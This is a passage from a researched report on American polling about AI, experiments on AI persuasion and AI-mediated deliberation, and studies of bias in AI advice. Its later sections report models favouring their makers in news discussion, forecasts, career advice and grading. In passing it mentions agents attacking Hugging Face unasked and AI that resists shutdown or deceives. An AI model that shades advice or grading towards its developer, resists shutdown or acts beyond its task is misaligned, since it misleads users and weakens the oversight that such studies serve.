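AP-NORC draws its respondents from a panel it recruits by random sampling, so nearly everyone in the country has some chance of taking part. Fox News draws names at random from a list of registered voters. An opt-in panel instead consists of people who sign up to take surveys, usually for small rewards. Pollsters then weight the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, education and past vote. Weighting cannot correct for differences they have not measured, such as a greater interest in technology among people who fill in online questionnaires. A margin of error also means less for an opt-in panel, because it describes the chance error in random sampling, which these panels do not use.

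Some respondents on opt-in panels click through without reading, and some may not be people. Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* (2026) responds to news stories that seemed to predict the end of the polling industry. Careless respondents who tend to agree with any statement they are shown would inflate a figure such as the 82% above. They would distort the ranking less in a forced choice, because their answers would split more evenly between the options.

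The AI Policy Institute uses opt-in panels. It gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks, and in 2023 it had YouGov repeat some of its questions, with closely matching results. The match is some evidence that the institute's panel suppliers are reliable, but weaker evidence that opt-in panels are, because YouGov's panel is also opt-in.

On the question of pace, AP-NORC's 64% is close to the figure in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, where 6 in 10 registered voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 71% from an Economist/YouGov poll in May. Opt-in panels like YouGov's may therefore add some points, but they do not appear to create the majority. The polls also differ in date and wording.

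An advocacy sponsor has more influence over which questions people hear and which answers make the headline. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, commissioned a poll of 1,978 registered voters in November 2025. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) leads with the finding that 75% want a single national AI policy, which might suggest that voters want Congress to stop states from passing their own laws. The AI Policy Institute's headline finding is that only 16% would bar states from regulating AI.

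Both can be true, because half of the institute's respondents would let states regulate until Congress passes a federal law. Adding the 16% gives 66% who favour an arrangement that could end in one national policy. They disagree with the industry about what should happen in the meantime.

Sponsors also do not always get the number most useful to them. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported on a September poll for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry opposed in his failed run for Congress. Half of the 1,502 registered voters polled said AI was moving too fast, a lower share than in any of the other polls that asked about pace.

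### Strong enough to change a vote?

Support for US leadership in AI looks stronger or weaker depending on where one draws the line. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June thought it extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in AI, and another 34% thought it somewhat important. Together these groups make up 77%, almost the same as Gallup's 79%, but nearly half of them thought it only somewhat important. An opponent of a slowdown who quotes the combined figure is counting many people who might give up the lead without much regret.

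The same caution applies to worry about AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 80% of 1,397 adults were concerned in March and 38% were very concerned. The Daily Beast's *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum* cites a CNN poll in which 88% worried about AI becoming smarter than humans. People can worry about AI and still feel obliged to keep up with it. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a March Ipsos poll in which 66% thought AI development needed to slow down and 76% thought people needed to keep up with it.

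The public route looks weakest in how much importance voters give AI. In the poll for Bores's organisation, AI ranked last among 13 issues voters cared about. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, placed it 29th out of 39, though it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year.

Other polls seem to contradict this. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% of voters call it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. In a survey of 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters, 91% wanted their party's candidate to have an AI policy, according to the South Korean report *美 민주당 지지층, 차기 대선 후보에 "AI 기업 선거자금 거부해야"* in Segye Ilbo. A group that supports regulation presented the survey results at an event for Democratic strategists.

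But respondents can say that a candidate should have a plan without giving up a plan for health care or wages, and in Harbath's question they may have cared only about the jobs. In a ranking, respondents have to weigh issues against each other, which is closer to what they do when they vote.

An invented example shows why the strength of voters' views matters to a legislator. Suppose 64% of voters want AI to slow down and one in 50 of them would change their vote over it, which is about 1.3% of all voters. Suppose also that 8% want AI to go faster and one in five of them would change their vote over it, which is 1.6%. The legislator would lose more votes by siding with the group that wants a slowdown, even though it is eight times as large.

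Data centres may matter more to voters, because people can see and hear them. In *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), survey researchers report that 65% of 1,000 adults surveyed in August opposed a data centre in their community. Of these opponents, 48% intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with a Democratic vote after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

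This does not show that data centres changed anyone's vote. The researchers measured opinions and vote choice at the same time, and voters who had already chosen a Democrat may have picked up the view from the campaign. It is also weak evidence that people want to slow AI down. When asked why they were opposed, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment and 13% mentioned distrust of AI or its makers.

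A voter who does care about the pace of AI also needs a candidate to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither. Even among people who identify with a party, only about half thought their own party was better on the issue. Thirty-one percent approved of Trump's handling of AI.

Trust in companies is also low. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. When Fox News asked in December who should oversee AI, 61% chose some part of government (26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president), although the technology industry was the most popular single answer, with 28%. When the AI Policy Institute asked who should lead on safety standards, 62% said government and 24% said companies.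 The public broadly agrees that government should take the lead but is divided over which part of it. In Fox News' poll on the use of AI, 63% also doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly.

### What people expect of others, and of AI

A cascade also depends on what people expect of others. A pollster could measure this by asking people to guess what share of the country wants AI to slow down and comparing their guesses with the actual share. Asking members of Congress the same question would show whether they know how common this view is. The polls above asked people for their own views. The closest they came to measuring beliefs about others was an AI Policy Institute finding that 74% of respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue. These respondents expected others to care more about AI, but they may not have known that most people already favour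 caution.

The 2023 poll may have been news to at least one person in the industry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the results appeared to show a gap between elite and popular opinion, with ordinary people much more cautious. Without a survey of legislators, it is hard to say how many of them have noticed this gap.

All of these polls are American. The European science minister could learn little from them about his own voters, or about opinion in China.

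The public route also depends on people asking AI systems about politics, and so far most don't. AP-NORC found that 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot in the 2026 midterms, 12% to get information on how to vote, and 10% to get help deciding whom to vote for.

Trust in AI is also low. Fortune (2024) reported that about two-thirds of adults had little or no confidence that AI tools give reliable and factual information. In Quinnipiac's poll of March 2026, 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. Yet 51% had used AI to research topics that interested them, up from 37% a year earlier. People evidently use these tools without trusting them much, so Goldhaber's first condition, that people turn to AI advisers and also trust them, is at best half met.

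### Does knowing more make people cautious?

If informed people favour restraint, informing more people might increase support for it. The Future of Life Institute's survey seems to support this hope. Bryson Gillette asked respondents what AI can already do and scored their answers out of 16. About a quarter scored 12 or more, and 15% scored seven or less. Respondents then judged whether various risks were good or bad reasons not to develop "superhuman AI", the survey's term for superintelligence. Among high scorers, 79% called potential human extinction a good reason, compared with 48% of low scorers. High scorers were also more likely to say that superhuman AI should never be developed, or only after someone has confirmed that it can be controlled (72% compared with 49%).

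High scorers were also more likely to count curing diseases as a good reason to develop AI at the level of human experts (91%, compared with 68% of low scorers). People who knew more seemed to see both the risks and the benefits more clearly, or at least answered more firmly about both.

None of this shows that informing people changes their minds, because people who were already worried about AI may have read more about it. High scorers were also older and better educated. Age might explain part of the difference, though the polls disagree on whether older or younger people are more concerned. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, concern rises from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and over, while AP-NORC found people under 30 more concerned about the pace than people over 60.

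Part of the link between knowledge and caution may also come from how the pollsters defined knowledge. Two of the correct answers on their test were that AI can already deceive humans and that it can already act to prevent its own shutdown. Fewer than half of the respondents got either one right. Someone who had read nothing about AI but thought it sinister would have guessed both correctly and scored as more knowledgeable.

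Some respondents probably misunderstood the question about reasons, too. Across the whole sample, 23% called potential human extinction a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. A few may have meant it, but others probably meant that extinction would be bad. If low scorers made this mistake more often than high scorers, they would look less cautious than they are.

The results differ when people rate their own knowledge. In the same survey, 46% of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge supported unrestricted development, as did 39% of daily users. They may know things that a 16-point test doesn't measure, have jobs that depend on AI, or overrate themselves. In Quinnipiac's polling, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But 44% of the first group were also excited about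 it, compared with 12% of the second.

Survey trends do not show whether learning about AI makes people more cautious about it. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who call themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, and the share who think it does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. But the share who see more harm than good had already been 40% in 2023, and news about jobs or AI incidents could have caused both its fall and its later rise. To test whether information itself makes people more cautious, researchers have to give it to a randomly chosen group and compare them with people who did not receive it.

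## Experiments with the public: whether AI conversation and deliberation change views

Researchers have run very large experiments on whether talking with AI chatbots changes people's views, though seldom their views about AI itself. In most of these experiments, the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade the user to take one side of an ordinary policy question. The results are good evidence that talking with AI can change what people say they believe, but weaker evidence for the public route, which relies on advisers that inform people without trying to persuade them.

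### Thirteen points in a quarter of an hour

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and unusually persuasive people change others' minds. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an AI system or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. They were not told whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The four experiments produced 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best.

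| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

These figures are average movements along the scale, so 13 points does not mean that 13% of people changed sides. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

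Most of the gap seems to come from speed. The AI systems wrote replies averaging 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's reply length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37.

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), points to the same mechanism. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about political issues from a list of 707. A model instructed to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Extra training for persuasion made a model small enough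 to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Campaigners on either side of the AI debate could therefore probably afford a persuasive model, whatever the large developers allow.

Others have found more benefit from tailoring. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites an experiment by Matz and colleagues in which messages matched to the reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than general ones. It also cites Lin and colleagues, who found that facts and evidence persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, so the effect is not limited to Britain.

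However, many of the models' factual claims were wrong. In the 2025 study, fact-checking software, which the researchers tested against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Instructing one version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 claims per conversation and 30% of them (six or seven) were inaccurate, compared with roughly one inaccurate claim per conversation in the average condition. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making so many claims and were probably not the reason people were convinced.

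Users could not protect themselves by noticing the errors, since the share of inaccurate claims in the 2026 experiments had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Telling people that a message comes from AI may not help much either. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that people who know this are no harder to persuade.

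Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the people who had talked with the debaters, canvassers and AI systems to rate the same proposals again, and 2,782 did, a median of ten months after the conversation. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A voter who talked with an AI in January would retain about a seventh of the effect by a November election. One conversation is a poor model of an AI adviser, though, because people consult an adviser repeatedly. Repeated conversations might sustain or even increase the effect, but researchers have not yet tested this.

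The researchers also paid people to take part in these conversations. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines what people ask AI systems about politics when they aren't paid, and finds that 89.5% of users' messages involve looking things up, writing or handling documents. Someone who wants help with a benefits form hasn't agreed to a 15-minute argument, as the paid participants had.

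### Persuaded or better informed?

Persuading people means moving them towards a chosen view, which is different from helping them get better at telling what is true, whichever way that moves them. The 2025 experiments show how different the two can be. The researchers chose the side that each model argued for and balanced the issues between left and right, so the models can't have been arguing for the better side every time, but people still moved towards the model's side.

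People's own reports are not enough to show that they learned something. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes a chatbot that helps voters compare parties. Its users largely agreed that they understood the political landscape better afterwards, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. But in the contest with debaters and canvassers, feeling that one had learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) takes a better approach by measuring changes in political knowledge separately from changes in confidence, since a user who becomes more confident without becoming more knowledgeable is worse off than before.

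Luettgau and colleagues (2026), cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet oneself. The benefit is modest, but a public that asked an assistant instead of searching would still be better informed than one that did neither.

For AI risk, a study could separate persuasion from understanding by assigning people at random to one of four conversations. One assistant would argue for a slowdown, one would argue against it, one would have instructions only to answer accurately, and one would talk about cooking. Everyone would then answer factual questions, some of them awkward for each side. People who want a slowdown may not like to hear that Claude graded Anthropic's figure of 26%, and people who oppose one may not like to hear that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face unasked. (Finnveden's test for misleading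 systems works in a similar way.)

If the two partisan assistants moved their users 12 points in opposite directions without changing those users' scores, that would be persuasion. If the accurate assistant raised its users' scores, and they also became more cautious and remained so six months later, better understanding would be the more likely explanation.

The average view could stay the same even when this kind of learning takes place. Suppose half of the users start by thinking that the chance of disaster is 90%, the other half think it is 10%, and an honest assistant brings everyone to 50%. Every user has moved by 40 points, but the average is still 50%. A researcher who measured only the average shift towards caution would conclude that the conversation had no effect.

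Random assignment is also limited, because it can measure the effect of being assigned to a kind of conversation but cannot isolate the effect of what the chatbot said without further assumptions. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) illustrates this with a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll who are both assigned to have an uncivil political chat. Their chats will be very different because each person helps to write their own. Similarly, someone who already worries about AI will draw more alarming answers from an honest AI adviser than someone who asks it for stock tips. Comparing people who had frank conversations with people who had evasive ones would therefore partly measure differences between the people themselves.

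### From agreement to a signature

The public route also needs people to act. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults. AI systems tried to persuade some of them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, and chatted with the rest about a neutral topic. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

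Chatbots that changed attitudes more did not reliably collect more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, but with so few versions to compare, the researchers could have missed a modest link. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points. A combination of all the strategies, which included getting people to plan in detail how they would act, raised it by 23.7 points.

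Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, but if the pattern holds for AI, it matters because polls already find majorities in favor of caution. People who already think AI is moving too fast might be helped less by another fact about recursive self-improvement than by the name of their representative and a bill to mention.

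An assistant that volunteered this would be acting more like a campaigner than an adviser, but it seems fair to help someone who asks how to act on a view she already holds.

Researchers tested one other action besides signing a petition, and it also required little of participants. In the contest with professional canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A signature in a paid survey is little evidence that someone would vote against a candidate whose views on wages they prefer, which is a much bigger sacrifice than a few pence.

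Action may also count for less once AI makes it easy. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) describes a petition site that gave its users an AI writing tool. Human raters thought the later petitions were better written and more persuasive, but the petitions were no more successful. Before the tool was introduced, better-written petitions tended to be more successful, but afterwards that link weakened or even reversed. Good writing may have been a sign that somebody cared enough to put in the effort, which is no longer needed when AI can do the writing.

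### Few experiments on AI risk itself

Few experiments have tested how people respond to information about AI risk, and most of them are small or have no control group. They also mostly test talks, stories and slogans rather than AI advisers.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies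 went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times. Those who had heard only a little about the subject before moved up by 12 points on average, and those who had heard a great deal moved up by 3. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none moved up and two moved down. The newcomers may have learned something the others already knew, or they may just have been easier to persuade. The survey results fit either explanation. Without a control group, it's also possible that people gave higher answers because they had just spent an hour in a room where that seemed to be expected.

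The audience was also unusual in that its initial answer was about 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. One of the two researchers was the speaker. A comparison event with an equally able speaker on the other side would have been useful.

The way people hear about a risk also changes how much they worry. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about harm from AI. Concern rose whichever story they read, but it rose significantly more when the story had an identifiable victim than when it gave statistics. Advocates may find this useful, but it is also a reason for caution, because one person's story is usually weaker evidence about the size of a risk than a statistic is.

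A smaller pilot, *Effective AI Outreach*, reports that short explainers raised concern about AI and support for regulation among 100 participants. A sample that small can establish very little, and the author wants to build a mass movement for AI safety.

AI tools could write a vivid story for every user. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tests a tool that helps people imagine how a distant policy risk might affect them personally. The tool made the consequences more concrete, but some participants in an experiment on science funding thought the story focused too much on a personal predicament and lost sight of the policy. Stories about AI could have the same problem. If a bus driver read a story about losing her route to a self-driving bus, AI would feel more relevant to her, but the story wouldn't help her judge whether a waiting period for new models is a good idea.

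Advocates also disagree about which risks to mention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talk of extinction will not mobilise the public. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests a compromise. The firm ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026, using dials to record their reactions to messages about AI. It concluded that the account that worked with all of them began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, went on to the attack on Hugging Face, and only then raised catastrophe. Focus groups can help identify which message to test in an experiment, but they can't show that the message changed anyone's views, let alone that anyone would vote on those views.

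### A machine that drafts common ground

A person who talks with an AI adviser hears only from the adviser. In deliberation, people also have to answer one another, and AI can help as a mediator. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in 2024 and named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

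1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a large number of possible group statements from these opinions, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick the best ones, which the members then rank themselves.
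4. The members write critiques of the winning statement, and the system uses these to draft and select revised statements.
5. The members rank the revised statements, then choose between the top one and the original winner.

One question takes about 15 minutes. The researchers tested the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election in step 3 did the most to win people's approval.

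For example, five people might be discussing the pace of AI. Two want a pause in all training, two want no limits, and one wants a waiting period for new models. The first four all rank the waiting period second. If only first choices counted, the waiting period would come last. But three of the five prefer it to each of the other options, so a voting rule of the kind the system uses would select it. Such a rule could help a public that wants caution but is split over what to demand.

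Participants in the 2024 experiments endorsed the machine's statements more strongly than those written by human mediators. The machine was also faster, taking seconds rather than minutes. Participants approved of revised statements more than first drafts, and groups ended less divided than they began. When the researchers repeated the work with a demographically representative British sample, the views of different groups moved in the same direction on some topics. The machine's first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to the number of people who held them, but its revisions after the critiques gave minority opinions somewhat more weight.

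Agreement on a statement can be shallow, though. A draft wins by pleasing as many members as possible, and nearly everybody would accept "AI development should be careful and benefit everyone" but disagree once someone had to turn it into law. The system also combines opinions without checking them. If all five people wrongly believe that Claude already does research without human supervision, the group statement may well repeat the mistake.

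The 2026 reviews are cautious about use outside the laboratory. Tessler and colleagues themselves think the technology still needs empirical, technical and theoretical advances. De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum (2026), in *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy*, compared seven existing public deliberation platforms and found that four used no AI. Two of the other three were the chapter's own example platforms. The researchers also held workshops with 35 people from campaign groups and civic organisations. These practitioners struggled to bring in people who rarely take part, to build a shared picture of an issue, to show how a result came about and what it changed, and to connect the process with the institutions that make decisions. Faster drafting doesn't bring in people who rarely take part or make decision-makers read the result.

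Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, are more hopeful. They argue that AI could take over much of the summarising, translating and moderating that makes deliberation expensive, at little extra cost per person. They also warn that AI summaries often under-represent minority views and that sycophancy can amplify extreme ones. They want AI to be kept separate from formal decisions.

At present, only small groups deliberate seriously. A deliberative poll surveys a representative sample, gives it balanced information and time for discussion, and surveys it again. A citizens' assembly usually has between 50 and 200 members, who study an issue and make recommendations. According to the research that Enríquez and colleagues review, participants learn facts about the policy and tend to move towards more moderate positions. But their examples of assembly topics are electoral reform and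 climate policy, which may be poor guides to how deliberation would affect views on the pace of AI, a newer subject on which experts disagree much more.

If deliberation also made people more moderate about AI, it might reduce support for both a ban and having no rules, and increase support for something in between. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, likely voters already preferred standards to a ban, so a better-informed public might not side with supporters of a pause. A deliberative poll that asked a representative sample about Amodei's waiting period would be well worth running. However, participants who had spent a weekend on the subject would no longer be typical of the voters legislators have to face.

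### Experts who go on disagreeing

Most members of the public have not taken a firm position on AI risk, which may make it easier for them to converge. An adversarial collaboration, in which people who already disagree work through a question together, is a harder test. Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) organised one on AI risk. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reports that small groups of experts held structured discussions for months but converged little.

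Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract the arguments that guests made about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and 82% of the pairs contradicted each other. The disagreement came mostly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, which suggests that different goals are not the main reason the two sides disagree. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

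Evidence can in principle settle questions like these, unlike questions about what people ought to value. But some of that evidence would come only from a failure of superintelligence. Until then, two careful people can read the same papers and keep different forecasts because they started from different assumptions about how technology develops. Aumann's theorem, which assumes shared priors, doesn't guarantee that they will agree.

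This counts against Goldhaber's hope that good advisers would lead people to the same conclusion. The experts in the collaboration spent far longer on the question than a voter will spend with an assistant, and they had capable opponents to point out their mistakes. AI advisers might do better if they could find forecasts for the next six months on which the two sides differ, so that events could soon show who was right. Amodei credits his own change of mind to events. Koçak and colleagues expect a map of the disagreement to be more useful to observers and policymakers than to the people having the argument. Such a map would suit the European science minister, who has one evening to learn which forecasts his decision depends on.

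People can also agree on a policy without agreeing on the risk. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5% and someone who puts it at 25% could both support a 14-day waiting period if they thought its downsides were very small. They would probably disagree about a pause of several years.

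## Tests of AI advice: bias and flattery

AI models give nearly the same answer when asked how large the risk from AI is, whereas experts who argued about it for months barely changed each other's minds. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question in a 2023 survey, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%.

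Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, including published surveys of experts. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right, though a minister who heard that figure from three different models might think the matter was settled. Models from Chinese developers gave only slightly higher estimates than American ones, but for the same reason this similarity is not the independent check Finnveden hoped rival groups could provide.

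The models' estimates do differ a little by price, which is a rough guide to capability. A typical cheap model put the risk at 7%, and a typical expensive one put it at 13%. That gap could matter to the leader in the earlier invented example. When he expects voters to punish him for racing, he races only if he thinks the chance of disaster is below 10%, so he would race if he accepted the cheap model's estimate but not if he accepted the expensive one's.

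### Six votes against a pause

When asked directly about a pause, six models from six companies all voted no in Opper's *Should we pause the development of AI?*, an informal poll on an AI vendor's website. Most argued that nobody could enforce a pause and that less careful developers or rival countries would continue anyway. Several added that a pause would delay medical advances, and most wanted regulation or other safeguards instead.

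This is weak evidence, partly because the question covered "the development of AI" as a whole, with no time limit, so someone who supports Amodei's waiting period for new models could also have voted no. The models' preference for regulation over a pause also resembles that of the likely voters who chose safety standards over a ban in the AI Policy Institute's survey. But more people chose the pause in the Politico poll, which offered a similarly blunt choice between pausing and continuing.

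In some scenarios, the models do choose to stop. Opper also asked models to imagine being an early artificial general intelligence, an AI roughly as capable as a person across most kinds of intellectual work, that sees a 1% chance of disaster. Of 46 models, 28 voted to continue development. When Opper changed the scenario to near-certain catastrophe, 47 of 48 voted to stop permanently. A more useful version would set the risk at 10%, the estimate that models tend to give.

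A voter could also get either a verdict or a polite refusal from the same family of models, depending on how she asks. Gemini voted in the pause poll, but IBTimes UK describes an exchange in which it declined to take a personal stance on whether to sign a statement against developing superintelligence.

### A raise for the job title

Models may also overrate AI itself. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested 11 models in three experiments. In the first, the researchers asked for the five best investments, fields of study, careers or start-up ideas, without mentioning AI. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first when it did. It was in nearly every list of start-ups and fields of study, but in only 41% of the investment lists. Nobody knows how often AI should appear in such lists, so the researchers call this "prominence" rather than bias.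 Their prompts also asked what was best or most promising at the moment, which tends to bring up AI.

In the second experiment, the models estimated salaries for 2,004 jobs in American government records. Half were AI jobs, matched with the others by occupation, industry, state and pay level. The models overestimated pay by 11% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. The researchers then swapped the job titles within 495 matched pairs and changed nothing else. An AI title raised the estimate by about 10%, although the AI jobs in these pairs actually paid only 2.7% more.

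Any high-tech job title might raise the models' estimates, so the third experiment compared AI with similar computing fields. The models estimated how many degrees and other credentials university and college programmes had awarded in a year. Compared with the actual numbers, their estimates were about 28% more inflated for AI programmes than for the other computing programmes. All 11 models showed a bias towards AI in both the salary and the credential experiments.

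These results don't show that an AI adviser would argue against a slowdown, since a model that overestimates how fast AI is growing could also overestimate how dangerous it will be. They are more relevant to estimates of AI's benefits. In the invented calculation, an adviser that inflated the gain from racing from 10 to 11 would raise the highest risk the leader accepts from 20% to 21.6% (11/51). That small change matters only if the leader already thinks the risk is close to that limit.

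The lists may have more influence than the numbers. A science minister who asks which industries to support will often see AI at the top of the list. Once he has promised a region a data centre, he has a reason to oppose limits on computing power. But Trabelsi and colleagues did not test whether the models' answers changed anyone's decision.

### Loyal to the maker

Developers have a commercial interest in what their models tell people about AI companies. Finke and Casper (*Corporate Loyalty*, 2026) collected 206 negative news stories about seven such companies and had 21 of the companies' models discuss them. Other models scored how favourable each answer was. Finke and Casper then checked whether a company's models were more favourable about its own scandals than expected from how they treated other companies and how other models treated the same stories.

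On a scale where 1 means complete loyalty and 0 means none, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The researchers found no evidence of loyalty in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. These effects are too small for a user to notice in a single conversation. At each of the four companies whose models showed loyalty, the newest model was the least loyal. That may be progress, but newer models may also be better at recognising a test.

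The experiment cannot show where the loyalty comes from. A company could have trained it in on purpose, or it could be a by-product of training on what employees write about their employer. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model might have developed the tendency by itself, because protecting its maker's reputation helps it to survive. They point out that under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should be even-handed but also careful about damaging Anthropic's reputation.

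AI models' forecasts can also favor the company that made them. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user mentioned a possible investment in an AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower odds when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini leaned slightly against Google. The models might have taken the question to be about the company's own prospects, but the pattern was similar in another test, where the user asked whether *any* company would reach general intelligence with today's type of model and the company's name appeared only as a tag in a tweet.

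The same study found a subtler bias in career advice. A user with an interesting job had been offered a better-paid but duller one, and asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. When the offer came from Anthropic, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cited a paper about how employees can make dull jobs more meaningful in 50% of its answers, compared with 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. It mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, while most other models mentioned one less than 1% of the time. A minister would struggle to detect this sort of bias in a briefing, because he would have to know which papers were missing.

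Betley and colleagues also asked AI agents to pick the best of four answers to mathematical proof questions. One model had written all the answers, but each carried the name of a different model. Anthropic's agent picked the answer labelled as an older Claude model's 37% of the time and the one labelled as OpenAI's GPT-4o's 26% of the time. A fair grader would pick each about 25% of the time. Anthropic's own figure of 26% comes from one Claude model judging how much of a research task another Claude model completed. That task differs from picking the best proof, but the 37% result is a good reason to want an outside grader.

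The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude first, so the comparison may be unfair to Anthropic. The two studies also had different results for OpenAI, whose models showed slight loyalty to the company when discussing scandals but none in the forecasts or career advice.

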